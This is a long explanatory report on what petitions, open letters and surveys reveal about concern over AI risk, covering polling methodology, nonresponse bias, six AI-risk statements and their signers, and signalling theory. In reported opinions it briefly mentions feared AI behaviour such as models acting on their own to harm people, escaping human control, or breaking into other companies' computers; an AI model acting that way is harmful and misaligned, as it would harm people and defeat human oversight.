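# What petitions, statements and surveys reveal about concern over AI risk

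## What does it mean to measure concern about AI risk?

People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite how many others share their view. Their evidence usually comes from statements, surveys of specialists (mostly people who publish AI research) or polls of the general public. A statement, or open letter, is a public text that people endorse by signing. Much of the argument concerns existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

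Petitions, statements and surveys about AI risk record different things, though reports of them tend to sound alike. In May 2023 several hundred AI researchers and executives endorsed a priority by signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In September 2026 *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity, which is an opinion about what could happen. In November 2026 *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers chose a policy of slowing or stopping work on frontier AI, the most capable systems. These results don't by themselves show that experts and the public fear AI, because a person can give any of these responses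 without being terrified.

A headline may overstate how many people hold a view. Chivers (2026) is titled *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, but its summary concerns one researcher, who had quit the AI company Anthropic. Headlines from similar polling can also point in opposite directions. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024), a critique of public surveys about AI, notes that Google used a survey it ran with the polling firm Ipsos to announce global optimism about AI, while Ipsos published other results as "AI is making the world more nervous". The paper criticises both headlines for leaving no room for respondents who have worries but still expect the benefits to outweigh them.

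### Five things called concern

At least five different quantities go by the name of concern, and each needs its own question.

| What the question measures | An example |
|---|---|
| Belief about probability | How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction in the next hundred years? |
| Feeling of worry | How worried are you about AI? |
| Ranking against other problems | Which issue facing the country matters most to you? |
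| Support for a policy | Should the government slow the development of advanced AI? |
| Readiness to bear a cost | How much of your income would you give up to remove the danger? |

People can think AI is likely to cause human extinction without ranking it among their top issues. In the poll behind The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% of 3,008 registered American voters thought extinction from AI was likely, and 6% put AI among their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which is about nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Only about 2% of voters did both, so most of those who put AI in their top two did not think extinction likely. They were presumably concerned about jobs or something else.

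The magazine's phrase "don't care" is a harsh interpretation, because ranking questions limit how many concerns a person can name. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), for instance, has voters pick "the biggest issue facing the country today" from a list of sixteen, and then a runner-up. Someone who picks the cost of living and health care can't also pick AI, even if they worry about it.

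People can also think a risk is unlikely but severe. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked 1,100 people to rate statements about AI ten years ahead, on scales where positive numbers mean likely or risky and negative numbers mean the reverse. The statement that AI "decides about our death" averaged −33% for likelihood and +51% for risk, so the same respondents look relaxed or alarmed depending on which score is reported. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 American registered voters separately about the likelihood and the impact of 18 risks. Both groups rated existential risks as less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging. More than half of each group wanted international bodies and treaties to manage the risks. Although the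 groups agreed about which dangers are worst, voters were much more willing than experts to slow AI development.

People can worry about AI and keep using it. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI. In an Ipsos poll included in RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*, 63% of American adults agreed that AI products make them nervous and 63% expected to use AI tools more, so at least 26% must have said both. These answers are consistent, because one person giving up a chatbot does not change the odds of a catastrophe. Everyday use is therefore poor evidence of what the user believes.

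The share of people who support an AI policy can be larger or smaller than the share who fear AI. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reported that over 90% of Americans called it very or somewhat important for the country to set guardrails for AI. Fewer than 75% shared the fear in the title, so at least 15% wanted guardrails without it, perhaps because they worried about fraud or privacy. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they still preferred slowing development to stopping it. A researcher might put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and still oppose a national pause because she expects a less careful rival to take the lead.

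Support for a policy can also depend on whether the question mentions its drawbacks. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes an experiment from January 2003 in which 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq. When the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, support fell to 43%. Questions about AI policy often mention no drawback. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports an exception, in which 77% of respondents wanted businesses to get AI right "even if it means slower progress". Respondents who were not looking forward to that progress gave up little by agreeing.

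*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses an economic model, rather than a survey, to calculate how much consumption would be worth giving up to avoid extinction. In the model, a planner acting for everybody would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to cut an immediate 10% risk of extinction to zero. A voter who believes the risk is 10% but would not give up nearly that much may still be sincere, because one household's sacrifice would not remove the risk.

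### What each instrument lacks

The organisers of a statement can count its signatures, but they seldom know how many people had the chance to sign and didn't, so they usually can't calculate what share signed. They also seldom know why people didn't sign. Some disagreed, some disliked a phrase, and some never opened the email. Signatures are also hard to interpret because signing may have no consequences for the signer, whether or not they are sincere.

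A survey of specialists does have a denominator, because it starts from a sampling frame, the list of people it draws respondents from. The choice of frame determines who counts as an expert. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used researchers who had published at the three top machine-learning conferences in the previous three years, which leaves out engineers who build AI systems but don't publish. The weakness is the response rate, the share of invited people who answer. The team emailed 8,000 researchers and offered a $50 gift card for ten minutes of their time, but only 120, or 1.5%, agreed to take part.

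A good poll of the public begins with a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Bethlehem, in *Working with Response Probabilities*, calls this the scientifically sound method because it allows pollsters to compute unbiased estimates and a margin of error. Fox News (2026) came close to this by polling 1,002 registered voters selected at random from a national voter file. Other pollsters use an opt-in panel, a pool of online volunteers who usually answer for small payments. Either kind of poll can match the population in age, sex and region, but neither can ensure that respondents have ever thought about the question.

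Calling a sample "representative" doesn't guarantee much either. Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 44 academic papers that report public surveys on AI. Fourteen claimed a representative sample, but used the term so inconsistently that the reviewers describe an "illusion of representation". Ten did not report where they found participants, and only nine included materials such as the questionnaire, so readers cannot check what people were responding to in most of them.

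The reviewers apply the same criticism to their own pilot survey. They recruited 300 people in six countries through Prolific, an online opt-in platform, and kept 282, discarding 12 sets of answers that looked AI-generated or copied from the internet. They point out that they could have advertised the result as a study "across six continents", though it reached only fluent English speakers who had signed up to a website. Their counts come from a few computing conferences and two journals and leave out organisations such as Pew and Gallup, so they can't be used to judge the big national polls. Their main remedy, designing surveys together with the communities they study, might well produce better questions, but it would not show what the people who declined to answer think.

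### The arithmetic of refusal

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when those who answer hold different views from those who do not. Its size follows from a short formula. Give every person in the frame a probability of answering if asked, ρ (the response propensity), and an opinion, y, which is 1 for someone who is worried and 0 for anyone else. The error in the respondents' average is then roughly

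bias ≈ Cov(ρ, y) / ρ̄

Here Cov(ρ, y) is the covariance, which measures how much propensity and opinion rise and fall together, and ρ̄ is the average propensity. Bethlehem writes the numerator as a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, which is equivalent.

Take a field of 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 are worried. The worried answer surveys at a rate of 20%, perhaps because the subject matters to them, and everyone else at 10%. That yields 60 worried answers and 70 others: 130 in all, of which 46% are worried. The true share is 30%. In the formula, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.13 × 0.3 = 0.021, and dividing by the average propensity of 0.13 gives 0.16, the 16 points of error. Other response rates in the same field give these results:

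| Worried who answer | Others who answer | Number of answers | Worried share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 130 | 46% |
| 40% | 20% | 260 | 46% |
| 13% | 13% | 130 | 30% |
| 40% | 10% | 190 | 63% |
| 20% | 0% | 60 | 100% |

Doubling the response rate among both the worried and the unworried would not change the error. A 13% response rate doesn't bias the result if both groups answer equally often. But if reminders brought in only more of the worried, the response rate would rise from 13% to 19% and the error would double. The National Academies in the United States similarly warn that, in real surveys, extraordinary efforts to get answers from reluctant people may even increase the bias of some estimates.

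The bottom row shows a petition that only worried researchers sign. A fifth of them do, and the organisers publish 60 names. If the signers mean it, the list proves that at least 60 researchers are worried, which refutes any claim that none are. But the same list could have come from a field with 60 worried researchers or 900, so it gives a minimum number of worried researchers but not their share of the field.

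A low response rate increases the largest possible bias in a survey. Bethlehem compares official Dutch surveys, with response rates of around 60%, to a Dutch website where some 170,000 people, or 1.3% of the adult population, filled in a questionnaire in 2006. The largest possible bias was 0.8 standard deviations of the answers for the official surveys and 8.6 for the website. The same calculation gives 8.1 for Gruetzemacher's survey of experts, which had a response rate of 1.5%. The actual error may be small, and the formula doesn't give its direction. Even with a low response rate, a sampling frame (the list of people who could be invited) still has some value, because researchers can compare those who answered with those who did not on facts they know about both, such as country or seniority, and adjust the results. They can't make this comparison for an open website, which has no list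 of the people who did not answer.

### Answers that depend on the question

Even if everyone answered a survey, framing effects might make the result misleading. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording, format or order rather than by a change in what it asks. In a 2005 Pew survey, 51% of Americans favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", while 44% favoured letting doctors assist them "in committing suicide". Tahaei and colleagues note that even near-synonyms such as "concern", "worry" and "fear" may produce different results. A headline that swaps one for another may therefore misreport a survey. Researchers can measure such effects by giving different wordings to random subsets of respondents, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) did in its survey of AI researchers.

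Survey respondents choose "True", "Agree" and "Yes" more readily than their opposites, whatever the question. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* presents evidence that this tendency, called acquiescence, distorts estimates of how common a belief is. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a question in a vulnerable format, which asks how far respondents agree "that AI requires regulation", and one in a less vulnerable format, which asks them to place AI on a scale from opportunity to risk.

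People with no opinion may also make up an answer on the spot. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers "non-attitudes". In the late 1950s, interviewers asked the same American voters the same policy questions two years apart. On a typical question, only about 65% took the same side both times, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered at random.

A "no opinion" box lets people without a view say so, but Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) suggest in *The Impact of “No Opinion” Response Options on Data Quality* that it may also give people who do have a view an easy way to avoid working out their answer. Asking the same people again later is a more direct check on whether they have a view, but most of the studies in Tahaei and colleagues' review asked only once.

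## What did the signers of AI open letters endorse?

Everyone who signs an open letter endorses the same text, including any words they would have left out, whereas pollsters can test several wordings. Six statements about advanced AI drew wide attention between 2015 and 2026. They range from a mild request for more research to an attack on a single company, and only one includes the word "extinction" in the passage that people signed.

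### The letters of 2015 and March 2023

Three of the six came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists 11,251 signers for the earliest, a 2015 letter on research priorities. It summarizes the letter as saying that AI has such great potential that it is "important to research how to reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls". The letter didn't require anyone to delay anything, and researchers could sign it whether they expected disaster or no serious harm for a century.

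The Future of Life Institute (2016) says that every published signature goes through email confirmation, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review. It marks a name as "verified" only if it has been in touch with the person directly or has found a public declaration that they signed.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published in March 2023, was much more specific. Signers asked every AI lab to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. AI development in general could continue. Labs and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree to pause quickly. The letter also listed seven things for developers and policymakers to work on, including a dedicated regulator, watermarks for AI output,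 liability for harm and public funding for safety research.

Signing therefore meant endorsing about a dozen proposals at once, along with several different reasons for them. The reasons in the letter's opening range from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might replace people and the loss of control of civilisation. Most signers were not promising to change their own work, because only a few companies were training models anywhere near that size.

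Sources disagree on how many people signed the letter. Fortune (2023) reported over 1,100 names on 29 March. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) put the total above 50,000 within two months, but FLI's page lists 31,810. Perhaps the higher figure included submissions that FLI had not yet checked. The lower figure is safer to cite because it comes from the organiser. FLI's page also gives an address for people who believe their signature "has been added in error", so the organisers evidently allowed for mistakes. Slightly more people, 34,378, signed FLI's earlier letter against autonomous weapons.

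### One sentence about extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. Signers endorsed a single 22-word sentence, which makes reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a "global priority alongside" other dangers to society, including pandemics and nuclear war.

The CAIS statement ranks priorities. It doesn't give a probability or date for extinction, explain how it would happen, or propose a way to prevent it. Even the ranking is loose, because "alongside" could mean that the three dangers deserve equal effort or only that all three belong on the list. CAIS said it wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts take the most severe risks seriously. People who already held this view privately would learn how many others held it, and would know that the others had learned this too.

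CAIS sorted the signers of its May statement into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The scientists included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The notable figures included Bill Gates, a US congressman, a climate scientist and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Many of these signers had not signed the pause letter in March. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, recalls Altman's complaint that the March letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The May statement did not call for a pause. Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, the best-known signers of the March letter, did not sign it, and neither did anyone at Meta.

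The number of names on the CAIS list is an even weaker measure of support than the number on FLI's, because CAIS published only the names it considered notable enough. It asked people to confirm by work email and listed several hundred of them.

### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute made a new policy demand on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. Signers of the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* call for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the project has "strong public buy-in".

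The pause letter used GPT-4 as a benchmark and gave a minimum length in months. This statement does neither, and it doesn't say who would decide when scientists agree or how much public support is enough. It is also unclear exactly what the statement would prohibit. A note above it describes superintelligence as AI that would far outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI that beats all humans at "most cognitive tasks", a lower bar that AI would presumably reach sooner.

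Prominent signers disagreed about what they had asked for. In the same press release, Max Tegmark, FLI's president, says that "experts want to ban it", while Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He sees it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. Both readings fit the text. The prohibition would work like a safety test if developers could meet the conditions in a few years, but it would be permanent if they never could.

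The first signers were a much more political group than the scientists and executives who signed in 2023. Hinton and Bengio signed again, and the new signers included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; evangelical leaders; a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Prince Harry.

Members of the public could sign too, and they make up nearly all of the total. The Future of Life Institute announced more than 15,000 names on the first day. One version of the statement's page shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō. By 2026 the institute was showing 134,015. In the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence*, plex (2025) guesses that Ekō checked its names less thoroughly. Even if every name is genuine, the total can't be read as a number of experts.

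### Employees of the AI companies

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) was open to a much narrower group. Its 1,386 signers work for companies at the frontier of AI development and include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief executive of Anthropic.

The text's signers warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, which brings "a real risk" that AI capabilities will grow faster than people can understand or control. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that work. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and they left open whether and when the tools should be used.

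The signers' own comments differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll could imagine an urgent need for a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, was "not in favor of stopping". John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signers and that "they don't want a pause", which may well be true of most of them but clearly isn't true of all.

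This is the only one of the six letters for which anyone has a rough estimate of how many people could have signed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post by thezvi from the day after the letter's publication, quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with the number of employees LinkedIn showed for each company.

| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn |
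|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These percentages are approximate. The Google row counts signers from all of Google, including at least one from its cloud business, but its employee count seems to cover only DeepMind. The 9.8% for Anthropic doesn't measure how many of its staff agree with the statement, since some who didn't sign may never have seen it. The post's author adds that senior people signed at a much higher rate than the 4% for the three companies together.

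*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list of signers from 28 July. Of the 1,134 people on it, 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. Both companies endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). About three-quarters of the early signers were therefore backing a position that their employer also took in public. The list includes recruiters, salespeople and a content producer as well as research scientists, so it would be wrong to describe the signers as "1,386 AI researchers".

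Outsiders can look up most of the 1,134 people on the list, but 267 appear only as "Anonymous" with a company name. One well-known OpenAI employee said he had signed with his real name but that the organisers preferred to list him as "roon", his online pseudonym.

### A judgement on one company

The last of the six, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that suits it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power".

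The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has described its part in the statement in two ways. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), it wrote that it had "joined" a coalition of prominent figures. Six days later, in CAIS's newsletter *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote that CAIS had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signers. The second account fits better with the statement's website, where the contact addresses belong to CAIS. Signers have to confirm by email.

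Most of the signers at the top of the list are professors, many of them in mathematics, philosophy or law. They include three winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI. Other signers include the founders of several groups that want to halt AI development and Guillaume Verdon, who, under the name Beff Jezos, founded a movement to speed it up.

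Verdon could sign without conceding that AI is dangerous. The text mentions AI escaping human control only as something Anthropic warns of, and it criticizes the company for not acting on that warning. Someone who thinks the warning is nonsense can make the same criticism.

The table sets the six texts side by side, with the kind of claim first.

| Statement | Date | What signers endorsed | Signers | Check on names |
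|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-priorities letter (FLI) | 2015 | Priority: study AI's benefits and pitfalls | 11,251 | Email, spam filters, staff review |
| Pause letter (FLI) | March 2023 | Policy demand: stop training systems above GPT-4 for six months | 31,810 | FLI's usual checks |
| Extinction sentence (CAIS) | May 2023 | Priority: extinction risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Several hundred | Work email; CAIS selected names to print |
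| Superintelligence statement (FLI) | October 2025 | Policy demand: prohibition until two conditions hold | 134,015 | FLI's usual checks; some names came through Ekō |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | Factual warning, and a request for tools to slow AI | 1,386 | Employers shown; almost a quarter of early signers anonymous |
| *The MisAnthropic Statement* | November 2026 | Judgement: Anthropic is not safe | Over 1,000 | Email |

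### Why people who disagree sign the same text

If people sign only statements they fully agree with, adding a claim can reduce the number of possible signers but never increase it. Suppose that 80% of a field would accept each claim and that people's views on different claims are unrelated. Then 80% could sign a text with one claim, but only 0.8⁵, or 33%, could sign a text with five. Real opinions tend to be correlated, so the actual loss would be smaller.

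Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, told Fortune that he kept the 2023 statement short partly because "people might object to small details". The short wording helped attract even people who doubted the word "extinction". One was the security expert Bruce Schneier, who wrote two days after the launch that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He thought AI belonged with pandemics and nuclear war as a danger to take seriously without panicking.

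A longer text can draw equally broad support if its wording is vague. According to thezvi, a supporter of *Pacing the Frontier*, its drafters made three choices that let more people sign. They asked for preparation rather than action, wrote "pace" where earlier campaigns had written "pause", and did not spell out the threat to human survival. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks that AI on its present course would probably kill everyone, objected to this vagueness. He argued that outsiders would take "emerging risks" to mean AI models that break into other companies' computers, while many signers had in mind machines that replace humanity. Thezvi agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but considered that the right decision, since a blunter text would have lost signers.

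The November statement accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", a phrase that signers could endorse for opposite reasons. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that CAIS's complaint is that the company lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. An advocate of open-source AI could take the same words to mean that Anthropic wants strict rules that would burden its smaller rivals. One signer would want tougher laws and the other would want fewer, and neither would have misread the phrase. Hendrycks said openly that "people in this coalition disagree on almost everything".

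Signers who agreed about the risk also didn't necessarily agree about what to do. Hendrycks and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023. By November 2026, Amodei had asked for tools to pace AI development and was taking his company public, while Hendrycks was campaigning against that company as unsafe. Both positions were compatible with the 2023 statement because it included no specific actions.

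### What early signers of the pause letter thought

The pause letter is a good test of how much signers agree with a detailed text, because two people then studying at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked them. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec studied the letter's early signers for a course. They emailed the first hundred who had a public email address, and almost every early signer with a link to MIT. FLI had personally approached hundreds of the early signers weeks before publication, so these were people whose names the organisers wanted.

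The students emailed 143 people, of whom 37 (26%) contributed. They report speaking to 21 signers, and the other contributors filled in a form. The contributors included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads, on five continents.

Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed had expected one. They were also split on whether they wanted a pause. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought it would be wise to "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit". Two computer scientists objected to the letter itself: Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

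They signed anyway because they wanted the letter to have an effect, even if it wasn't the one named in the text. Reiner hoped it would give companies an excuse to be careful. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was aiming at regulators, and said that a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Others wanted the public to pay attention. Struckman and Kupiec found fairly modest common ground among the signers. All of them thought that companies were developing AI too fast, none would leave it entirely to the free market, and all were excited about some part of the field.

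These signers mostly feared things that had already begun. A large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn of. Most brought up job losses, while hardly anyone mentioned the environment. Vardi expected more convincing phishing emails, and Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, expected criminals to fake kidnappings with cloned voices. Phillip Isola, who works on computer vision at MIT, worried most about weapons. Winfield was angry about the pay and treatment of the workers abroad who filter violent content for technology companies. Several feared that a handful of companies would become more powerful than most governments.

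Many of these worries stemmed from a technical problem, which is that nobody understands how large models arrive at their output. The signers thought it was bad engineering to release such models to millions of people. Arguments about existential risk usually start from the same problem, but only a few of the signers accepted their conclusions. One was James Koppel, a software researcher, who thought it unsafe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4 and would give up powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

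It would be a mistake to cite the pause letter as a list of experts who expect AI to kill everyone. It would also be unfair to say that signers who don't expect this signed under false pretences, because the letter's second paragraph raises propaganda and job losses before it mentions machines that replace people.

The study can't show how common each view was, even among the early signers. In the main text, Struckman and Kupiec mostly write "many", "several" or "a few" rather than giving numbers. If the "large majority" who foresaw no apocalypse was 30 of the 37, the share among the 143 could be anywhere from 21%, if all 106 who did not contribute foresaw one, to 95%, if none did. The students describe their sample as "exceptionally small" and openly biased.

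Some of the bias may come from timing, because most of the conversations took place in late April and early May, after a month of public argument about the letter. Some signers may have played down their agreement with a text that colleagues were attacking. The people interviewed also read and approved how the paper presents them, which protects against misquotation but gave them a chance to soften what they had said. The extra emails to MIT gave that university more weight than it had on the list. At least one of the people quoted, a former Microsoft executive, hadn't signed the letter.

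The results also don't extend to the tens of thousands who signed later without an invitation. Those people had seen the headlines, and may have been more frightened than the professors or more willing to sign things. The study leaves out experts who shared the signers' worries but refused to sign because they disliked the proposed pause. Vardi signed despite disagreeing with nearly all of the letter, while someone who objected only to the six-month pause may have refused.

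## How much does a signature reveal about what the signer believes?

A signature is evidence of a belief only to the extent that people who hold the belief are more likely to sign than people who don't. Moshe Vardi signed the 2023 pause letter even though he disagreed with almost every line, so readers of a list of signatures need some idea of how often people sign statements they don't believe.

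Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why. Write B for holding the belief and S for signing:

P(B | S) = P(S | B) × P(B) / [P(S | B) × P(B) + P(S | not B) × P(not B)]

P(B | S) is the chance that a signer holds the belief. P(B) is the share of believers in the whole field, and P(S | B) and P(S | not B) are the rates at which believers and non-believers sign.

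In the earlier example of an imaginary field of 1,000 researchers, 300 believe in the danger and a fifth of them sign. That gives 60 signatures, and the rest of the list depends on how many of the other 700 sign.

| Non-believers who sign | Names on the list | Believers among signers | Believers among non-signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 74 | 81% | 26% |
| 15% | 165 | 36% | 29% |
| 20% | 200 | 30% | 30% |

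The longest list of signatures is the least informative about what the signers believe. If 20% of believers and 20% of non-believers sign, a signer is no more likely to be a believer than anyone else in the field. But the organisers have nearly three times as many names to announce as they would if only 2% of non-believers signed.

Nobody seems to have measured how often people with and without a given belief sign any of the AI letters, and the rates would differ from one belief to another. Few people who think extinction risk deserves no attention would sign a sentence that calls it a global priority, so a signature is good evidence that the signer doesn't hold that view. It is much weaker evidence of whether the signer puts the risk at 1% or 50%, because people with either estimate could readily sign.

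### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it, whether or not the sender is sincere. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can be informative, but only when the sender and receiver want roughly the same thing.

In their main example, the sender knows a number between 0 and 1, which here stands for how dangerous AI is. Every value is equally likely. The receiver wants to respond at exactly that level, while the sender always wants a response that is higher by a fixed amount, b. If b is 0.1, the sender can't credibly report the exact number, because the receiver knows that the sender would exaggerate. The most the sender can convey is whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The receiver then responds at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.65 or 0.15.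 A sender who knows that the danger is exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so either message is equally good. If the danger is above 0.3, the sender prefers the high message, and if it is below, the low one, so both messages are honest. Once b reaches 0.25, the receiver learns nothing from the sender.

By this logic, a vague statement that AI is dangerous enough to deserve attention may be more believable than a precise estimate from the same people. If someone would want strict rules for AI at almost any level of danger, a reader can learn little about the danger from their signature, even if they are honest.

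Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how an act can be more convincing than a message. Suppose that half of all workers produce 1 unit and the other half 2, and that employers can't tell them apart. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, but each unit of it costs the weaker workers 1 and the stronger workers ½. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching that level raises a worker's pay by 1, but it costs a weak worker 1.5 and a strong worker 0.75. Only the strong workers get the education, so employers can use it to identify them.

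A diploma can signal ability because less able students find it harder to earn. An act that is equally attractive to everyone reveals nothing, even if it is expensive. A costly signal of belief must therefore be something that most people who don't hold the belief would not think worth doing. Giving up shares in an AI company costs a sceptic and a believer the same money, but the believer may find the loss worthwhile, for example because it means no longer helping to build a dangerous machine.

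### What changes the cost of signing

Signing can also be risky, depending on who sees the signature. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies to let staff criticise them in public. The four current OpenAI employees all withheld their names. Two years later, hundreds of OpenAI staff put their names to *Pacing the Frontier*, which their employer had officially endorsed.

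Employer approval makes signing easier for everybody, including people who have no strong opinion but want to please a boss whose name is on the list. A staff letter that puts pressure on the employer is harder to sign. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported on a February letter urging the leaders of both companies to resist the Pentagon's demands over military AI. By one evening that week, just over 40 people at OpenAI had signed, out of a staff estimated at fewer than 10,000. That is a little over 0.4%, compared with the 3.3% of OpenAI's staff who signed in July. The letters covered different subjects and the February count was an early one, so employer approval may explain only part of the gap.

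Concern for their reputation once discouraged people from signing anything about extinction. In The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, Dan Hendrycks, who organised the one-sentence statement of May 2023, called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private. Anyone who signed after Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio was at least joining respected researchers. A professor whose laboratory depends on a company's grants may hesitate to call that company unsafe, while one whose funder worries about AI risk has a financial reason to sign. Former employees may also face legal risk if they agreed not to disparage the company.

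Anonymity removes most of these risks, but it could make signatures either better or worse evidence of belief. If fear was keeping believers from signing, anonymity lets more of them sign. It also makes it easier to sign without much thought.

### What share of AI company staff signed?

The share of staff who signed is easiest to estimate for *Pacing the Frontier*, though the estimate depends on who counts as relevant staff. LinkedIn counts that Andrew Trask compiled in late July 2026 total 26,259 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The final 1,386 signers would be 5.3% of that total, but this figure is slightly too high because some signers work elsewhere. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) lists Meta and Microsoft among their employers.

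Other denominators give very different figures. Alphabet, Google's parent, had nearly 200,000 employees in 2025, according to Axios. Counting all of them, plus about 10,000 at OpenAI and the more than 5,000 that *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported for Anthropic in November, lowers the share to about 0.6%. If instead only half of the 26,259 do technical work and every signer is one of them, the share of technical staff who signed is 11%. Roughly one in twenty staff at the leading labs signed, with a wide margin of uncertainty.

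The count also grew quickly. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, 28 July. *Pacing the Frontier* showed 1,171 a day later, Le360 reported 1,273 on 30 July, and the total later reached 1,386. This 22% rise presumably came from more people hearing about the letter, rather than from an equal rise in concern inside the companies.

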